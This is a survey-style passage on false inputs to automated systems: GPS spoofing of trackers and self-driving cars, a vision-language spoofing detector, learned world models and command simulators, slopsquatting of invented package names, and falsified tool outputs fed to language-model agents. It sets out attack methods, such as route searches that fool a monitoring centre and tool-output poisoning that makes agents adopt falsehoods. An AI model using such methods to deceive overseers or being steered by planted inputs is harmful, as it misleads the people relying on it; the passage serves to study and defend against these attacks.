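Phones and tracking devices also contain motion sensors. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, a gyroscope measures turning, and a magnetometer works as a compass. False satellite signals do not affect these sensors, so they seem to offer the independent source that a consistency check needs. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018) studied whether these sensors would expose a false route.

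In their scenario, the driver is the attacker and tries to deceive a monitoring centre, such as a security company tracking a van that carries banknotes. The driver can't open the tracking device or change its software but can send it false satellite signals. The device then reports a false route, while its motion sensors record the van's real movements. If both routes have similar turns at similar distances, the sensor readings seem to confirm the false route.

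Regular street grids make such pairs easy to find. Most of Manhattan's streets are straight and most of its turns are close to 90 degrees, so a sequence such as right, left, left fits many routes. Narain and colleagues' software calculates how common each combination of turn and road curvature is in a city. It multiplies these probabilities along a route and gives priority to routes with high scores, because they are likely to have the most similar routes elsewhere. It then searches for real roads that match the chosen route so closely that the sensors would not reveal the difference.

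How closely they must match depends on the sensors' errors. Narain and colleagues estimated these errors from about 140 drives recorded on four models of phone. The gyroscopes measured three-quarters of turns to within 5.5 degrees. The accelerometers were far less reliable, giving distances between 0.1 and 5 times the true distance. Narain and colleagues therefore allowed the distance driven between two turns to be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.3 times the reported distance.

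They simulated 1,000 trips of 1 to 21 kilometres in each of ten cities. In every city, at least 10% of the routes let the driver reach points up to 30 kilometres from the assigned destination without a detectable mismatch. In Manhattan and Chicago, more than 40% of the routes allowed a deviation of at least 15 kilometres. The driver could reach fewer places in cities with irregular streets, such as London and Frankfurt. Longer trips also reduced the options, because a long route is more likely to include a stretch of road with no close match elsewhere.

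A compass should help detect false positions when the attacker can only transmit radio signals, since it distinguishes a street running north from an identical one running east. A driver who has the tracking device within reach could falsify the compass readings too. Narain and colleagues built a device that did this to a phone using controlled magnetic fields.

The simulations show that matching routes exist, but they do not show that a driver could deceive a working monitoring centre. The search compared turns, distances and curves but not stops, so a van's reported position could keep moving while the van waited at a red light, which could reveal the deception. In a later conference presentation, Narain and colleagues described a spoofer that adjusts the false route in real time for traffic, lights and stop signs.

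The monitoring centre can also use the same search with the scoring reversed, so that the software picks the route with the most unusual turns and curves, which has the fewest doubles. In preliminary simulations for Chicago and San Francisco, assigning these routes greatly reduced the number of places a dishonest driver could reach. More accurate motion sensors had a similar effect, but they would have to be aviation or military grade and would cost several thousand dollars.

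### When a car combines several sensors

Self-driving cars need to know their position to within centimetres, so they combine satellite signals with other sensors. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined the positioning software in Apollo, the system that runs the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving taxis. The software uses GPS, motion sensors and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the shape of the car's surroundings. It matches the lidar's scans to a detailed stored map to get a second position that does not depend on satellites.

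The software weights each source by its stated uncertainty. In a simplified example, GPS and lidar put a car at two points a metre apart. If each has a standard error of 10 centimetres, the best estimate is halfway between them. If the lidar's standard error rises to 30 centimetres, perhaps because of rain or an outdated map, the estimate moves to 10 centimetres from the GPS position. The software also uses a residual test to reject any reading too far from its current estimate.

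These safeguards usually worked. Shen and colleagues took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched for the false GPS readings that would do the most damage in each ten-second window. A car has to move about 0.9 metres sideways to leave a local road, and in 76% of the windows no attack they tried could shift the car's estimated position that far. The first false reading shifted the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and the lidar supplied five corrections before the next false reading arrived. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the estimate never moved more than 8 centimetres.

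But in 14% of the windows the error exceeded 2 metres. In these periods the software's position estimate was less certain, usually because the lidar readings were too. The software therefore gave GPS more weight, which moved the estimate towards the false position and away from the lidar's. Eventually the lidar readings were so far from the estimate that the residual test rejected them while still accepting the false GPS readings, so nothing corrected the error. Shen and colleagues call this the "take-over effect".

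As on the yacht, correcting for a false position moves the vehicle off course. If the software places the car half a metre to the right of its lane's centre, the car steers half a metre to the left. Shen and colleagues designed an attack called FusionRipper, which waits until the software is vulnerable and then increases the false offset exponentially. They tested it on six recordings of real drives, giving each attack up to two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attempts produced a deviation large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took under 35 seconds on average.

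An attacker would not know the best settings in advance. When Shen and colleagues chose settings from earlier trials that avoided obvious safety problems, the success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These figures all come from recorded sensor data, so they measure errors in the software's estimate rather than crashes. The attack also requires a following vehicle that can accurately track the target's real position. Shen and colleagues assume the car's obstacle-detection system does not check whether the car is in its lane. A car that independently checked the lane markings might detect the deviation before it left the road.

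The lidar readings were genuine throughout the experiment, but an attacker could try to falsify those too. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) surveys 71 papers on self-driving cars, drones and other robotic vehicles, and describes attacks on lidars, cameras, motion sensors, microphones, radar and ultrasonic sensors. It identifies 103 ways false sensor data could lead to a harmful action, 26 of which earlier researchers had demonstrated.

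### What an attacker has to know

All these attacks relied on knowing what the target would check and how much error it would tolerate. Ships drift with currents, phones can report a car's position hundreds of metres off, and accelerometers measure distance poorly, so each check had to allow errors as large as the attacker needed.

The same applies to a 2% limit on the invoice agent's exchange rate. An attacker who knows the limit will choose 1.16 instead of 1.19, which passes the check and makes the invoice $200 too high instead of $500. The limit is still worthwhile, but the attacker can use it to work out how much they can overcharge.

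The attacker does not need complete knowledge. FusionRipper still succeeded in more than 80% of attempts without the best settings. Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker misjudges the driver's destination by up to a kilometre. In the median case, the predicted route still shared about half its length with the real one, because routes to nearby places tend to start the same way. That was enough to steer the driver for the first part of the trip.

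Secrecy offers limited protection for the same reason. A monitoring centre can hide its exact alarm threshold, but a driver who knows how inaccurate phone sensors are can estimate how much error the centre must tolerate. Hidden checks are most useful when they test something the attacker has not considered. The driver who noticed the missing petrol station compared the map with a detail that the route search had ignored. Zeng and colleagues suggest automating this comparison with a camera and image-recognition software that check street signs and landmarks against the map.

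### A vision-language model as detector

A vision-language model processes images as well as text, so it could in principle compare what a camera shows with what a navigation system reports. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026, manuscript under peer review) describes a detector built around such a model. The model receives images from a car's front camera and a sentence giving the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate over the last four seconds. It classifies the car's manoeuvre as driving straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. Separate software works out the manoeuvre from the positions reported by satellite navigation, and a fixed rule raises an alarm if the two results disagree for long enough.

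Aldeen and colleagues tested two open models that are small by current standards, with seven and eight billion parameters. Without extra training, the models named the right manoeuvre only 32% and 23% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four options. After training on driving data from Tokyo, both reached 95% on drives the researchers had recorded in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. When the researchers removed the images and left only the sensor data, accuracy fell to 86% and 82%.

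The researchers created the attacks by altering only the recorded satellite positions. For a false turn, they mirrored the car's track so that a left turn became a right turn. A mirrored track would often cross buildings or fields, so they used route-matching software to move it onto the nearest real roads and checked the results by hand. For an "overshoot" attack, they froze the reported position while the car kept moving. For a "stop" attack, they made the position drift along a road while the car stood still.

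| Attack | Cases | Correct with LLaVA-Next | Correct with NVILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False turn | 10 turns | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 20 four-second windows | 20 | 20 |
| Overshoot | 60 four-second windows | 56 | 53 |

In most of the error windows in the overshoot test, the model classified a moving car as stationary. This matches the frozen position, so the attack goes undetected. In the remaining three, the model mistook straight driving for a turn. Aldeen and colleagues point out that these errors would still reveal the attack, since a turning car is moving. Counting them as detections raises the rates to 95% and 91.7%.

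The samples are small, so even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. Consecutive four-second windows share 11 of their 12 images, so 60 windows may amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

Aldeen and colleagues report no false alarm rate for unaltered drives, but their other results suggest it could matter. On the Alabama drives, one model recognised only 83% of the windows in which the car was going straight, and the other recognised 92%. The alarm rule requires repeated disagreement, which should filter out some of these mistakes, but real attacks are so rare that false alarms could still outnumber correct ones.

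The attacks were also easier to detect than those of Zeng and of Narain. A frozen position conflicts with the car's speedometer reading, and a mirrored turn conflicts with its gyroscope reading, so a simple comparison should catch many of them without a vision-language model. The detector already uses such a comparison to determine when to call the model about a possible stop or overshoot attack. While choosing which sensor readings to use, Aldeen and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on motion data alone. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken classifications, was 96%. They don't say which drives this figure covers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95%, but it raises doubts about how much the larger model adds.

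A false route like those Zeng and colleagues designed would probably pass the check. When the phone shows a right turn, the real car also turns right, so the model's answer matches the satellite track even though the car is on a different street. Aldeen and colleagues exclude attacks that leave the manoeuvre unchanged, including gradual drift. Their rule also treats a satellite speed below 2 metres per second as standing still, so a false drift of 1 metre per second at a traffic light would not trigger an alarm.

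The model might expose such a route by reading street signs, but Aldeen and colleagues trained it to recognise motion rather than places. This helped it transfer from Tokyo to Alabama, where the signs and road markings are different, but it also means that the detector does not use the clues that alerted one of the drivers in the simulator. Aldeen and colleagues conclude that an attack on both the satellite signals and the camera would fail, but they base this on other research into vision-language models. Their own tests assume that the camera images are genuine.

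The experiment also doesn't show how a language model reacts to a false reading, because the model in this detector never sees the satellite position. It describes the car's movement from other evidence, and ordinary software compares that description with the satellite position, so a false position can't influence the description. A language-model agent usually has the reading in its context when it decides what to do, and the reading may affect how it interprets everything else.

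That difference may become important for vehicles. In 2022, Xu and colleagues left out systems in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, because they considered such systems unready for commercial use. Aldeen and colleagues report that the industry is moving rapidly towards models that combine vision, language and control, and cite examples from Waymo and NVIDIA. If a false position enters such a model directly, a fixed rule may have no separate estimate to compare it with.

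The same choice arises when an agent controls a building's heating. Suppose a faulty or falsified thermometer reads 23°C in a room that is really at 16°C. An agent that sees this reading first may explain away a camera image of people wearing coats. If a separate model describes the image without having seen the reading, the false reading can't affect its description. A developer could test both arrangements with the same images and readings and count how often each leaves the heating off.

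## How an agent's world model differs from a fixed map

In several of the navigation experiments, a stored map limited what an attacker could do. Zeng and colleagues had to search for false positions that fit the real roads. The lidar in Baidu's taxis could contradict a false satellite position only because the software had a detailed map to compare its scans with. An agent that looks up an exchange rate or a supplier's bank details usually has no such map, so it has to judge the result by what its language model learned in training and whatever else is in its context.

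### What a map adds to a check

A road map stores the coordinates of streets and junctions. If a car's receiver reports a position in the middle of a lake, the software can reject it because the map contains no road there. The false signal doesn't change the map, so the same position will fail the check however often an attacker repeats it.

Maps contain errors too, but each error has a location, so a driver can report a missing new bridge and the publisher can add it without changing any other street. A map also has an edition date, and its edges are known, so the software can tell when a car has left the area it covers. But the software can't use a map to detect a false position that lies on a real road, which is why the false routes in Manhattan and Boston worked.

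Navigation apps also show live traffic, and that part of the map is not fixed. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) describes how Simon Weckert transported 99 second-hand phones in a handcart in Berlin in February 2020. Google Maps changed the road from green to red, although there were no cars there. The phones were really there, so a test for counterfeit satellite signals would have found nothing wrong. The app wrongly inferred a traffic jam from the crowd of phones.

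Raponi and colleagues point out that an attacker can fake a traffic jam without a handcart of phones, by using software to emulate hundreds of phones on one computer, each reporting an invented position. An attacker could also spoof the satellite signals at a crowded event in Rome so that visitors' phones appear to be on a street in Manhattan. The same methods could hide a real jam by reporting normal speeds.

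False traffic reports change which real roads a navigation app recommends, but they can't add a street to its map. The road network therefore remains usable as a check even when the traffic data is wrong.

### Two kinds of world model

A world model predicts what an agent will observe next. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, a study of the security risks of such models, write this as

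*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ; *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ),

where *o*₁ to *o*ₜ are the observations so far, *a*₁ to *a*ₜ are the actions, including the one under consideration, and *ô*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted next observation. Suppose an agent has seen a room stay at 16°C and now switches on the heater. A reasonable world model predicts about 17°C for the next reading. If the thermometer shows 23°C instead, the gap of 6 degrees is a reason for doubt, much like the residual in a power grid.

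In most agents, the world model is implicit. The language model learned a great deal about how rooms warm and what euros cost by learning to predict text, but no separate component holds this knowledge. Other systems add a trained simulator, a second model that takes a proposed action and writes out the expected result without carrying out the action. The agent can rehearse a plan of several steps by feeding each prediction back into the simulator.

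An agent's world model covers far more than a road map does. A map can place a supplier's address on a street, but it can't show whether the supplier sells steel or flowers. A language model may notice that an invoice for steel comes from a florist, or that its date is earlier than the order's, without a programmer having to write a rule for each case. When something looks odd, the model can also ask a question that nobody planned, such as who signed for the delivery, and use its tools to look for the answer.

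### Incoming text can change the expectation

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, are like a fixed map in that they don't change when an agent opens a web page. But software can't look up a fact in the weights the way it looks up a street on a map. It has to run the model on a context, and that context may already contain the claim the model is supposed to check.

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, measured how much a false claim in the context changes a model's answers. They gave eight open models questions from standard multiple-choice tests, with a wrong hint added to each question. One question was why magnets stick to a refrigerator door. Option A was that the door is smooth, and option B, the right answer, was that it contains iron. The prompt ended with "(hint: the correct answer is A)".

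All eight models became less accurate. They came in four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer, and in every pair the larger one lost a smaller share of its original accuracy. Samsami and colleagues found that the larger models were not simply ignoring hints, since correct hints brought every model close to a perfect score. In all but one family, the larger model was also better at following an instruction to choose a wrong answer on purpose.

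The near-perfect scores show that the models gave a lot of weight to unsupported assertions. Each model must have accepted correct hints on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. As in the grounding dilemma, accepting hints this readily also leaves the models open to false ones.

The models date from 2024 and are weaker than those in current agents. The hint was also part of the question, not a tool output, and came with no evidence. The size of the drop therefore can't predict how often an agent will repeat a false search result. Measuring that takes separate experiments. A changed answer also doesn't prove a changed belief, since a model might read the hint as an instruction about which letter to give.

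A developer can partly separate the agent's expectation from the claim by having the agent record an expected range before it looks anything up. A web page it reads later can't change the recorded range, but a range wide enough to allow for the model's vague knowledge would still include the false rate of 1.19 from the invoice example.

### How coherent a learned map is

Researchers can compare a learned world model with a real map if they train the model on journeys. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a series of compass directions. They then trained language-model-style networks to predict the next direction. The networks never saw the researchers' map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches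 of street.

The networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of the game Connect Four to show that a legal next move is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

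They therefore used a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a coherent map should treat the two cases alike. The network trained on shortest routes did so 10% of the time, and the best network, trained on random routes, did so 50% of the time.

The inconsistency matters when a journey includes a detour. Vafa and colleagues gave each proposed turn a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal turn chosen at random. The share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so roughly a third of routes of that length would include at least one detour. The fall of 30 percentage points suggests that most of those routes failed. Detours at this rate barely affected the network trained on random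 routes, presumably because its training data included many more ways of reaching each corner.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve the result on the same streets. They trained networks to predict up to eight steps ahead instead of one. They also added a training signal that tied each long-range prediction to the network's internal state along the actual route, to discourage the network from skipping over streets.

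| Network | Valid routes | Valid routes with 1% detours | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one step ahead | 99.3% | 69.2% | 0.11 |
| Predicts eight steps ahead, with the additional signal | 99.8% | 73.3% | 0.14 |
| Real map | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

As in the earlier study, the consistency score compares continuations after two routes to the same place. Better training helped a little, but a network that was almost perfect on ordinary journeys still failed on more than a quarter of journeys with occasional detours.

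These errors are difficult to find and repair. The network contains no list of streets to inspect, so Vafa and colleagues had to generate thousands of routes and reconstruct the map they implied. That map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A developer who trains a network further to correct one street has to test whether its other routes have changed.

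A network also assigns impossible moves a small probability, whereas a map gives them a probability of exactly zero. Zhong and colleagues measured the probability of particular illegal shortcuts on an artificial street plan with 100 junctions. A network trained to predict one step ahead gave such a shortcut a probability of about 0.002%. Training it to predict four steps ahead raised this to about 0.013%, because the shortcuts led towards the right destination. The additional signal lowered it to 0.008%. The difference from zero is tiny for a single turn, but it means that the network has no firm limit that rules out a false input.

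These networks learned only routes, so their scores don't measure how coherent a general language model is. Vafa and colleagues also tested general models from 2024 and earlier on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it was consistent only 21% of the time about which further clues were possible. Newer models may do better. An agent that needs a street can also look it up on a real map, but it has no equivalent reference for most of what it reads online.

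### Unknown age and uneven coverage

The training cutoff that a developer publishes for a language model differs from a map's edition date. Something that appeared shortly before the cutoff may be in only a few training documents, so the model may have learned it badly or not at all.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) describes an example on GitHub, where programmers share code in folders called repositories. Users often ask a coding assistant to download a repository by its name alone, but the full address also contains the owner's name. If the assistant doesn't look up the owner, its language model has to supply one from memory. For recently popular repositories, most of them created in 2025, the models named the wrong owner 92% of the time.

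A map that predates a housing estate shows an empty field where the estate now stands. When the language models didn't know who owned a software project, they supplied a plausible name, and their answers gave the coding assistant no sign that anything was missing. Someone else can then register that name and put a different project at the address the model gave. Spira and colleagues showed that several commercial coding assistants would download such a substitute.

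### Simulators that predict terminal commands

An agent with terminal access can delete files that it can't recover. One proposed safeguard is a simulator trained to predict a command's output before the agent runs it. The agent runs the real command only if the predicted result looks safe. This makes the simulator a sanity check on the agent's plans, but a wrong prediction is itself a plausible false input.

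Imgrund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a script meant to clear old files from a project's workspace. The script finds the workspace through a variable called GITHUB_WORKSPACE, which GitHub's automated build system normally sets. The simulator treats the variable as set and predicts a harmless clean-up. But the variable is not set on the agent's machine, so the terminal treats it as empty text. The path no longer starts in the workspace, so the command deletes the contents of /bin, a folder of programs that the system needs.

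The prediction would have been right on most machines that run such a script. It was wrong here because the simulator relied on what is typical, and the result depended on whether the variable was set on this machine. One harmless command would have checked this.

Imgrund and colleagues identify seven causes of wrong predictions. They call four of them fundamental, meaning that a better simulator is unlikely to remove them:

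- **Running time.** For some programs the only way to find out how long they take is to run them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.
- **Chance.** Some programs use random numbers, or run several processes whose order varies. If three processes each write a letter to the same place, the result may be XYZ on one run and YXZ on the next.
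- **Missing knowledge.** A command can change its meaning from one version to another, and the simulator may not know which version the machine has.
- **External environment.** The result may depend on the time, the network or a connected device.

The other three are instruction injection, code that looks like a familiar routine but behaves differently, and very long outputs, in which the simulator loses count. Imgrund and colleagues think better models could in principle fix these.

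The researchers tested two simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld (introduced in June 2026) and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), on 700 short scripts, 100 for each cause. A free language model wrote the scripts, so an attacker could produce similar ones cheaply. Each simulator had to predict what the terminal would show after 30 seconds, and the researchers ran the same scripts on a real isolated system to compare. The table gives the share of scripts for which the prediction matched the real output exactly.

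| Cause | Considered fundamental | Qwen-AgentWorld | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Yes | 48% | 31% |
| Chance | Yes | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | 41% | 9% |
| External environment | Yes | 5% | 11% |
| Very long outputs | No | 25% | 16% |
| Misleading code | No | 91% | 31% |
| Instruction injection | No | 96% | 55% |

Imgrund and colleagues state that attackers can cause mispredictions with a success rate of up to 95%. This figure comes from the scripts that depend on the external environment, where Qwen-AgentWorld predicted only 5% of outputs correctly. It counts every wrong output, even a printed time that is one second off, so it doesn't measure how many attacks would do harm. On the same scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, which normally shows whether a program succeeded, 87% of the time. The researchers tested the simulators without an agent,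 which might have noticed a problem or refused to run the command.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the 95%. One script checked the state of a network connection called eth0, which the test machine didn't have. Both simulators predicted that it was up, and Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning justified this by referring to a typical Linux system with networking. Both also predicted success more readily than failure. For the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right exit code 49% of the time and CWM 1%, compared with 97% and 88% for scripts that finished normally.

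Both simulators also underestimated running time in 95% of cases when the researchers allowed a full hour, and 21% of the scripts had still not finished by then. One unfinished script calculates a value of the Ackermann function, which takes an enormous number of steps. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct answer, 65,533, but did not predict that the script would run out of time before producing it.

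A simulator's training data can also be newer than the software on the machine it simulates. In February 2026, a new version of a standard Linux toolkit added a short option to a command that reports file sizes. Both simulators had learned the new option and predicted that it would work, but the test machine ran an older version and the command failed. Predicting the failure required information about what was installed on that machine, which a later training date would not have provided.

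Qwen-AgentWorld scored 91% on misleading code, which supports checking meaning. One script looked like a standard search routine, but a reversed step made it run forever. Qwen-AgentWorld detected the reversed step, while CWM predicted the output of the normal routine.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the simulator details of the actual system and having the agent first look up values such as the date. The real command must use the same values, or the prediction will no longer apply. For results that depend on chance, they suggest running the simulator several times to see how much its predictions vary. They did not test these measures, and they advise developers to treat both the agent and the simulator as untrusted.

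### Names that a model already expects

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name, mostly from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these invented names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, then register one of them and upload malicious code. The next agent that comes up with the name will find that the package exists. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this slopsquatting in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

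Zeng and colleagues could only use false positions that already fitted the map, because they couldn't add a street to Manhattan to make a false route work. But anyone with an email address can add entries to a registry, so an attacker can find out which entries the model expects and then create them.

This is practical only because many of the invented names recur. Root.cz reports on a study in which Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code. When they repeated the same question ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% appeared only once. About 38% of the invented names were blends of two real ones, which makes them easy to believe.

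Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same questions on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the original study, invented names made up an average of 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. In the new one, the rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%. The new figures come from the fourth version of the study, for which Churilov checked every name against the live registries. Rates in earlier versions were about a quarter higher, mainly because some correct code had been counted as invented.

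All five models invented the same 104 package names, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Outsiders can't register all of them, because registries block some names and reserve others for particular organisations. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and documentation, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. If so, better training at one company would not fix the problem at the others.

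The models answered from memory in this test. An agent that looks up each package name in a registry before installing it would catch invented names that nobody has registered. But *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholder packages or lookalikes. Looking up those names would seem to confirm the model's mistake.

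Of 2,282 invented package names that Churilov collected, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some registrations may be defensive. The list of shared names was online by mistake for half a year, which made it possible to test whether publicity increases the risk. Names on the list were registered no more often than the rest, but the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect only a roughly tenfold increase. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

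Invented names have reached real software projects in other cases too. In an experiment published in March 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting in place of a real package. Root.cz reports that his empty package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months and that Alibaba copied the mistaken installation command into its documentation. Download counts don't show how many people followed a model's advice, because automated systems also download new packages.

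Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes a package name that spread before anyone had registered it. A researcher at Aikido Security found the name, react-codeshift, in AI-written instructions for agents. It was apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and the reference had spread to 237 GitHub repositories. The researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and the package was then downloaded.

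Such copies could also affect later models, because developers train language models partly on public code. A future model could learn react-codeshift from those repositories as if it had always been a real package, and an attacker could plant a name in the same way. If a volunteer adds a false street to a road map, the publisher can trace the edit and reverse it, but a developer can't simply delete one repository's influence from a trained model.

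Criminal use is harder to establish. In October 2025 the security company Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages, and linked the packages' names to slopsquatting. Root.cz counts it among the first large campaigns of this kind to become public. The link is based on the pattern of the names, which does not show how many victims got a name from a language model.

An agent can also pick up an unregistered package name from a source it has good reason to trust. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) covers an experiment with files that companies publish to help AI agents read their websites. Researchers found that some of these files pointed to packages nobody had registered. They registered one, and a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour. No model had invented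 the name, but the agent had no more reason to doubt it than the name of a genuine package.

Mynavi News advises checking that a package exists and also checking its publisher, release history and dependencies, which are harder to fake than a name. An attacker can register react-codeshift in minutes but can't give it five years of past releases, although one who took over an old, neglected package would get its release history.

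## Experiments with a single falsified tool output

An agent that looks up the chancellor of Germany may already have an answer from its training. If a researcher makes the search tool return a different, false name, the agent has to choose between the two. Experiments of this kind measure how often a model gives up a correct answer for a false one. Researchers can also try different falsehoods to see which ones models accept.

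### Earlier tests with supplied passages

Researchers first studied this conflict by putting a passage with an altered fact into a model's prompt. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) describes two early experiments with different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models strongly preferred what they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues (2023) found that a model could be very receptive or very resistant to a passage, depending on how the passage was framed.

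Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's acceptance of false information depends on the size of the error and on the model's confidence. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They altered the answer in the document, for example by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.1 and 10. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document was changed to 300 mg.

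Acceptance generally fell as the error grew. It also fell as the model became more confident in its unaided answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability the model assigned to the answer's words. Each 10-point rise in that probability lowered acceptance by 4.5 percentage points for the type of question with the strongest effect and by about 1 point for the type with the weakest.

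When only the model's own answer was correct, GPT-4o followed the false document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was correct, both followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling the two situations apart, since a general tendency to reject documents would have made it reject more of the correct ones too.

These models are more than two years old, and none had to call a tool. The standard prompt also told them to use the retrieved text, and most tests supplied only one document. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer for the false one in 38% of cases, down from 58%.

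### Falsifying three kinds of tool

Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own tool calls and falsified the outputs. They tested 14 models with a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor that runs Python programs.

In the search test, each query returned up to five results. A separate language model rewrote them so that the planted answer fitted the surrounding text, and the altered results could not contain any detectable form of the correct answer. An agent could not find the correct answer by searching again, so the experimenters had the same control as Zhan and colleagues' "Man-in-the-Tool".

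In the sub-agent test, each agent had to summarise three documents identified by title. It never saw the documents but could ask a sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each. The 45 documents were 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers published after the models' training data ended. In the main test, one central claim in each sub-agent summary was false. For example, in the summary of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the false claim was that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. In another version, Yang and colleagues kept all the true claims and added a false one.

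The code executor ran the agent's program correctly, but the software then altered every number in the output. For small errors, it multiplied or divided the result by a factor between 1.01 and 2; for large errors, the factor was between 2.01 and 101. In half the problems, it also reversed the sign. If the correct result was 200 and the factor was 1.2, the agent might see 240, 166.7, −240 or −166.7. The 300 problems covered addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers.

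Yang and colleagues report two main measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which planted content that reached the agent appears in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

A fixed rule graded the arithmetic test, and a language model graded the search and summary tests. To check the search grades, three people labelled 200 answers. In 98.5% of them, the model agreed with the majority on whether the agent had adopted the falsehood. It missed three of the 31 adoptions and reported none that the people had not found, so it probably undercounted adoptions slightly. Summaries were harder to grade, and in 29 of 155 cases the three people each chose a different label. Yang and colleagues left these cases out. On the remaining 126, the model agreed with the majority 94.4% of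 the time.

### How often agents adopted the falsehood

The table gives averages for the most plausible falsehoods, which were real but wrong answers in search, a replaced claim in the summaries, and small errors in arithmetic.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Lowest and highest adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 41.1% (Gemini-3.7-flash) to 83.4% (GPT-5.4-nano) |
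| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 22.5% (Gemma-4-31B) to 61.4% (Gemma-4-12B) |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.9% (Muse-Glimmer-30B) to 60.4% (GPT-5.4-nano) |

Models that resisted one tool's errors often accepted another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. Being able to do a task unaided did not protect models either. The four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet their override rates on those problems were between 49% and 60%.

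Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also tried four stronger ones on 90 of the search questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% (23.5–50.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% (13.6–54.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% (25.6–54.3%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% (23.8–46.8%) |

The four models' override rates are lower than the 56.4% average in the main test. But each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it, and the intervals are too wide to rank the models. The rates also count only the runs in which the planted answer appeared, which was all of Grok 4.6's runs but only 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

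### Which falsehoods agents accepted

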